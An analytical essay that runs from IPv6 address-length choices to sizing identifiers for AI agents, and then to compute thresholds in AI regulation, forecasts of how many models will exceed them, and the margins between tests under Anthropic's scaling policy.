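The IETF first considered a 64-bit design. Most of its reviewers thought this too short for the hierarchy that a future Internet would need, but they disagreed about how much space real networks waste. Bradner and Mankin list four positions in the wider debate:

| Address length | Argument |
|---|---|
| 64 bits | Enough for present and future needs, while longer addresses waste bandwidth and encourage careless allocation |
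| 128 bits | Leaves room for machines to set up their own addresses and for complicated organisations |
| 160 bits | Matches an existing international standard |
| Variable | Adapts to each network and to future needs |

They chose 128 bits as the best compromise, and the result became IPv6.

The bandwidth objection was correct but fairly minor. Every message carries the sender's address and the recipient's, so 128-bit addresses add 16 bytes compared with 64-bit ones. That is about 1% of a 1,500-byte message but 16% of a 100-byte one, and the overhead matters more on slow radio links.

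The designers also wanted the extra bits for convenience. In 1994 they proposed that each machine build the end of its address from the 48-bit number in its network hardware, without help from a server. In a 64-bit address this would have left only 16 bits, enough for 65,536 networks. The HD ratio, by which 64 bits look ample for 10^15 machines, doesn't allow for a feature like this.

IPv6 uses even more bits for convenience. Huston describes the usual division, in which 64 bits identify a machine's connection, 16 identify networks within a site, and the remaining 48 identify the site. Three of those 48 bits are fixed, leaving 45. A presentation published by RIPE, a forum for European network operators, compared those 45 bits with a projected population of 10.7 billion in 2050. With one site per person, *H* is 0.22, below the level at which the telephone systems ran out of numbers.

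That is a much smaller margin than one would expect from 128 bits. At an HD ratio of 80%, 45 bits can comfortably serve about 69 billion sites, or six per person. They couldn't serve the 10^12 networks that Partridge and Kastenholz thought possible, which would require an HD ratio of 89%. The designers can recover some of this margin by giving each site a smaller block, because every bit they take from the site doubles the number of sites.

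Huston complained that the registries gave out the new addresses too freely. They let a provider ask for more once its HD ratio reached 80%. Under that rule, a provider with 8 million customers would receive a block 64 times as large as it strictly needed. Huston simulated IPv6 allocations using five and a half years of IPv4 records and found that a target of 80% used seven times as much space as a target of 94%.

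A factor of seven is less than three bits. Even with the 80% target, the simulated allocations used only about 0.04% of the space that those 45 bits provide. If the space in use doubled every year, addresses would run out a little under three years sooner under the looser rule. Stricter rules would save addresses, but providers would have to renumber their networks more often.

### Slow adoption of the longer addresses

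A longer address helps only if people use it. In *A Large Corporate User's View of IPng*, Eric Fleischman (1994) of Boeing warned the IETF that large companies had little reason to switch to a new protocol, because they buy applications and not network protocols. Boeing already ran at least 16 families of protocols and didn't want another.

A shortage of Internet addresses hardly affected a company like Boeing. It had nearly 100,000 machines on its internal networks, and Fleischman wrote that companies typically gave only one in every 1,000 to 10,000 machines direct access to the Internet. At those ratios, Boeing could have met any requirement to use the new protocol by converting 10 to 100 machines into gateways. Fleischman thought it was unrealistic to expect every IPv4 user to switch eventually.

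Partridge and Kastenholz also worried that larger addresses alone wouldn't persuade people to change, since faster routers and other workarounds could relieve the shortage more simply. They therefore proposed adding useful new features.

When PBS reported on Asia's shortage in 2011, the Internet industry was holding a World IPv6 Day to promote a protocol that the IETF had chosen 17 years earlier. IPv4 is still widely used. Homes and companies put many machines behind one public address, much as Fleischman expected with his gateways. The designers of IPv6 had left plenty of room for more machines, but nobody could use the new addresses to reach people who had only IPv4.

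Longer addresses also didn't help routers find paths through a larger network. Partridge and Kastenholz therefore required the burden on routing to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of networks. A thousandfold increase in networks would then increase the burden less than 32-fold. Bradner and Mankin warned that IPv6 wouldn't achieve this by itself, because slow growth in the burden depended on how carefully the registries assigned addresses.

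### Identifiers for AI agents

Anyone designing a registry of AI agents faces a similar choice. IDC's figures imply 25 million business agents in 2025. If that number grew 2.5x a year for 20 years, it would reach about 2 × 10^15, or more than 200,000 agents for every person on Earth. No electricity planner could prepare for that many agents, but a registry could accommodate them by making each identifier 27 bits longer than it needs to be today.

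The choice of unit matters at least as much for agents as it did for homes. IDC forecasts a billion agents in 2029, performing 217 billion actions a day. A registry that gave each agent one permanent identifier would need a billion identifiers. If it gave each action its own identifier and never reused any, it would need 1.6 × 10^15 for 20 years at that rate. Counting actions instead of agents adds 21 bits, while a safety factor of 100 adds only 7. Vecchi warned in 1994 that processes and services, as well as devices, might each need an address.

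The method of assigning identifiers also affects how long they need to be. A single registry can number agents in order and waste nothing, while a hierarchy of countries, companies and departments wastes space at every level. Companies can also generate identifiers at random, without a central registry or a hierarchy, but the identifiers then have to be long enough to make duplicates unlikely. The chance of a duplicate among *n* random identifiers of *b* bits is roughly *n*² / 2^(*b*+1) when that chance is small.

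| Number of identifiers | Numbered in order | Hierarchy at an HD ratio of 80% | Hierarchy at SITA's efficiency | Random, with a one-in-a-million chance of any duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 30 bits | 38 bits | 65 bits | 79 bits |
| 10^12 | 40 bits | 50 bits | 86 bits | 99 bits |
| 10^15 | 50 bits | 63 bits | 108 bits | 119 bits |

A 128-bit identifier is long enough in every case. A 64-bit identifier is enough for 10^15 agents in a well-run hierarchy, but if identifiers are random, there is about a 3% chance of a duplicate among only a billion agents.

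Saving storage is a weak reason to choose the shorter length, because identifiers for a billion agents take up only 16 gigabytes at 128 bits each, compared with 8 gigabytes at 64 bits. A registry also has less reason than Cerf had to reject variable lengths, because reading a longer identifier takes negligible computing next to the 10^11 or more operations a large model needs for each token.

The other parts of a registry are harder to enlarge. Someone has to verify who owns each agent, update the record when the owner changes and remove agents that have stopped running. If checking one agent took a person a minute (an invented figure), checking a billion would take about 8,000 people working 2,000 hours each. Doubling the identifier's length would not reduce that work.

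## Margins in AI safety tests and compute rules

Checking AI models takes staff, so a regulator choosing which models need close scrutiny has to forecast how many will qualify. Most rules select models by training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts. Companies have also used compute in their own safety policies to decide how soon to retest their models.

### The legal thresholds

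The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Developers of these models have to evaluate them, test them with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026).

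Several US rules set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. They include California's SB 53 and the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule from January 2025 that the government later withdrew.

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold can rise quickly. According to Epoch AI, only two models used more than 10^23 FLOP in 2020, but developers released over 40 such models in 2023. By May 2025 there were at least 324.

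### Forecasting the number of models

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) begins by projecting the size of the largest training run. In the median scenario, spending on chips for that run grows about 3x a year and reaches $200 billion by 2030. Computing power per dollar improves 1.3x a year, and runs get about 13% longer each year. Together, these make the largest run's compute grow about 4.4x a year, close to the 4.6x trend that Epoch AI wanted to extend.

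Most models use far less compute than the largest one. Epoch AI expressed the compute of each past model as a fraction of the largest run and assumed that future models would follow the same distribution as those from 2010 to 2024. It then projected how many notable models would appear each year, and how many would use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. ("Notable" models are state of the art, highly cited or otherwise historically important.) Finally, it drew the projected number of models at random from the distribution and counted those above the threshold.

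| Epoch AI's scenarios | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| New notable models in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, above a tenth of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The cost of the largest cluster varies 33-fold between the scenarios, but the number of models in 2030 varies less than ninefold. In an invented example, 200 models are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a 10,000-fold range of compute. If every model used three times as much compute as expected, only about 24 more would cross a threshold within that range. By 2030 the largest runs should be so far above 10^26 FLOP that the total number of models matters more than the size of the largest.

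The aggressive scenario needs about 700 GW for training alone in 2030. Europe 2031's draft attributes to the AI Futures Project an estimate of 300 GW for all AI that year, less than half as much. Epoch AI calls this scenario's training power plausible but unlikely, so 528 is better treated as an extreme case than as an ordinary high estimate.

A regulator could still face more than 528 models, because the law doesn't exempt models that Epoch AI would leave out as not notable. Of the 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, only 84 were notable and had a compute estimate. For thresholds two or three orders of magnitude below the largest training run, Epoch AI warns that the true number could be at least four times its projection. By 2030, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would be about that far below the largest run, and four times the median projection is 940 models.

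GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, made a similar forecast in 2025 using Epoch AI's data. It expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 (both 90% intervals). Epoch AI's median scenario has about 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2028 and 235 by 2030, which suggests roughly 140 to 155 at the end of 2028, around the top of GovAI's interval. Because the two forecasts share a dataset, any models missing from it would make both too low.

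### Comparing the forecasts with known models

Epoch AI also keeps a list of 33 named models above 10^25 FLOP, but its newest entries date from mid-2025, so it can't be used to test the forecasts for late 2026. Two of the listed models are above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26. Grok 4, which isn't on the list, is a third. Epoch AI's median projection was 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026.

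The shortfall may not be real. Eight of the 33 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute figure, and any of them could be above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP, though it can't confidently rule out that they are above it. If all 22 were above 10^25 FLOP, the total would be 55.

When developers don't publish enough detail, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its test scores. On models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Twelve of the 33 models are within a factor of 2.2 of the 10^25 threshold, though Epoch AI had better evidence for some of them. A regulator relying on outside estimates will therefore misclassify some models near the threshold, and needs developers to report their compute.

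A more recent number from the Commission's inquiries counts companies rather than models. In October 2026 the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety measures, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Some of these companies may have several models above the threshold and others none.

### Thresholds that rise with the largest run

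A regulator could cover every model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, instead of setting a fixed threshold. GovAI's median forecast is that such a rule would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The number stays fairly steady because the threshold rises with the compute that leading developers use, so the count depends mainly on how many developers can keep up with the leader.

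A steady caseload is much easier to staff. Epoch AI's median scenario adds about 155 models above 10^26 FLOP between 2028 and 2030, or about 78 a year. If reviewing one model took five people working for a year (an invented figure), this fixed threshold would require about 390 reviewers, and the relative threshold about 75.

The number of models above a threshold set relative to the largest training run is no easier to predict than the number above a fixed threshold. In Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030, the number of new models trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute ranges from 3 to 56. This 19-fold range is wider than the range for the total above 10^26 FLOP, because the relative count depends heavily on how many companies can afford to compete.

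A relative threshold can also jump when one company releases a very large model. Before Grok-3, the largest model with a compute estimate on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok-3's release in February 2025 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about nine times as high. A new model with as much compute as GPT-4o (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP) would have been covered in January but not in March. Developers couldn't be sure in advance which rules they would face, because the threshold would depend on a competitor's secret plans.

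The biggest problem is that dangerous models could no longer be covered by the rules, without having become any safer. The threshold would rise about 5x a year if the largest runs kept growing at their recent rate. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year, according to estimates cited by Epoch AI. Two years after a model had just met the threshold, a developer could match it with 80 to 700 times less compute than the new threshold.

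Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines a frontier model as one that was in the top ten by training compute when it was released. This definition is useful for tracking the leading companies, but a model ranked eleventh may still be able to help someone build a weapon. A regulator could reduce that risk by keeping a fixed compute threshold for basic reporting and using a relative one to decide which models get a full review.

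### Testing before a model becomes dangerous

Companies that test for dangerous capabilities face a different forecasting problem, because a model that passes today's tests could become dangerous before the next round. Early versions of Anthropic's safety policy dealt with this by using effective compute, which combines growth in training compute with improvements in algorithms. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency both triple, effective compute grows ninefold.

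Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that the tests would give a warning before a model reached the danger level. By 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a routine preliminary assessment and a comprehensive one. Anthropic would carry out the comprehensive assessment if effective compute had grown more than fourfold, or six months had passed, since the last one.

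The time that a multiple buys depends on the growth rate:

*months = 12 × log(multiple) / log(yearly growth)*

In its current policy, Anthropic uses ninefold growth a year as an example and describes a doubling of the rate of progress as 81-fold growth. The middle row of the table combines Epoch AI's figure of 5x growth in training compute with its highest estimate of growth in algorithmic efficiency, 5.3x.

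| Yearly growth in effective compute | Months to grow 4x | Months to grow 6x | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9x | 7.6 | 9.8 | 3x |
| 26.5x | 5.1 | 6.6 | 5.1x |
| 81x | 3.8 | 4.9 | 9x |

Suppose a company retests after every fourfold increase, and the danger level is at least six times the warning level. A model that scores just below the warning level on one test will be at nearly four times that level by the next, which leaves a factor of as little as 1.5 before the danger level. The company would then have about 2.2 months to finish the tests and add protections at ninefold growth a year, or 1.1 months at 81-fold growth.

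This assumes the company knows where the danger level is. If that level is really only three times beyond the warning level, the model will pass it before the next test.

Training compute can also grow by more than the safety margin from one model to the next. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used about 15 times as much training compute as Grok-2, not counting gains from better algorithms. A company with a sixfold buffer that tested only its finished models could exceed the buffer before its next test, so it would also need to test during training.

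### What Anthropic's policy requires now

An October 2024 review found that Anthropic's tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic couldn't confidently predict how much additional effective compute would make a model dangerous, so it relied on observations and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, but said numerical predictions might become necessary later.

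In the same review, Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it grows 3x between tests at the new interval, up from 1.7x at the old one, which is still well within a sixfold buffer. If the pace of progress doubled, six months would be too long to stay within that buffer.

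The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in effect since July sets the schedule without a compute multiple. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

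Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, so its policy calls for an overall argument about safety, supported by tests and other evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic had already written that it was becoming harder to rule out one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that ruling it out required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

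The new approach can cover improvements that add little training compute, which a rule based only on raw compute would not. But it relies on Anthropic to decide what counts as "significantly more capable". A fourfold increase in raw compute can be checked from the figures, though effective compute also required some judgment, because someone had to estimate the gain from better algorithms.

The policy has also become less strict about what Anthropic must do after a bad result. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. Under the current policy, it commits to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would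 set the pace. Even so, an early warning gives less protection when the company hasn't firmly committed to act on it.

A calendar schedule can still provide a margin if the interval shrinks when progress accelerates. Effective compute grows threefold in six months at 9x a year, and in three months at 81x a year. If the pace of progress doubled in this way, Anthropic could keep the same margin by publishing at the shorter end of its three-to-six-month range. The policy doesn't require this, and Anthropic struggled in 2024 to produce reliable tests in three months.

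### Whether compute still tracks capability

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is so uncertain and changes so quickly that fixed thresholds are likely to fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites her objection and describes several ways developers can make a model more capable without much more training. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. Developers can also use a large model to train a smaller one, a process called distillation, and keep the smaller model below a legal threshold.

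Inference is probably the largest gap in compute rules. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing compute thresholds and finds that none creates an obligation based on inference. It gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training in one system might require only 10^24 in another that reasons for longer or generates many answers to choose from. That would be a hundredfold reduction, whereas the EU and US thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

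Epoch AI estimated models' training compute from their test scores. For models whose actual compute differed by a factor of about 50, the estimates were within a factor of 2.2 of the true figure on average, so training compute was a useful guide to the capability of ordinary language models. Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models such as o1, because their scores also depend on how much compute they use to answer.

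One response is to count both kinds of compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of their logarithms:

*capability index = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)*

With equal weights, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP gets the same score as one trained with 10^26 FLOP if it uses 100 times as much inference compute. If inference has half the weight of training, the first model needs 10,000 times as much. A regulator would have to choose the weights, which may differ between tasks. Users can also let a model work for longer after its release, so a developer couldn't calculate a final score when training ended. The formula may help researchers compare models, but it would be hard to use as a legal test.

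A regulator could instead lower the training threshold to allow for inference. If extra inference compute might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP match one trained with 10^26, a cautious regulator could set the threshold at 10^24. This would cover many models that pose little risk, leaving the regulator less time for the dangerous ones. The lower threshold would also protect less as algorithms improve. At the rates Epoch AI cites, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could match one trained three years earlier with between 6 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

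A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models and still miss some dangerous ones. Raising it would reduce the number of models to review but miss more dangerous ones. *Beyond Training* concludes that training compute is still useful for a first screening, but regulators need other rules for what happens afterward. That seems right, since the developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it knows what the model can do. The results of capability tests should then determine which protections the model needs.

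One weakness of capability tests is that companies largely decide how to run them. Martino Lena points out that developers choose what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose that these were choices. She proposes a public classification of such choices, which would let regulators compare companies without making every company use the same methods.

The EU has considered criteria other than compute. In October 2025 the Commission's research centre published studies of training compute thresholds, safety benchmarks and the possible use of a model's reach to identify systemic risk, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). But LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of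 the compute threshold as a priority for the year and the criteria for systemic risk as a lower priority. If the Commission raises the threshold before it settles the other criteria, it will have fewer models to check but no better way of finding dangerous models below the threshold.
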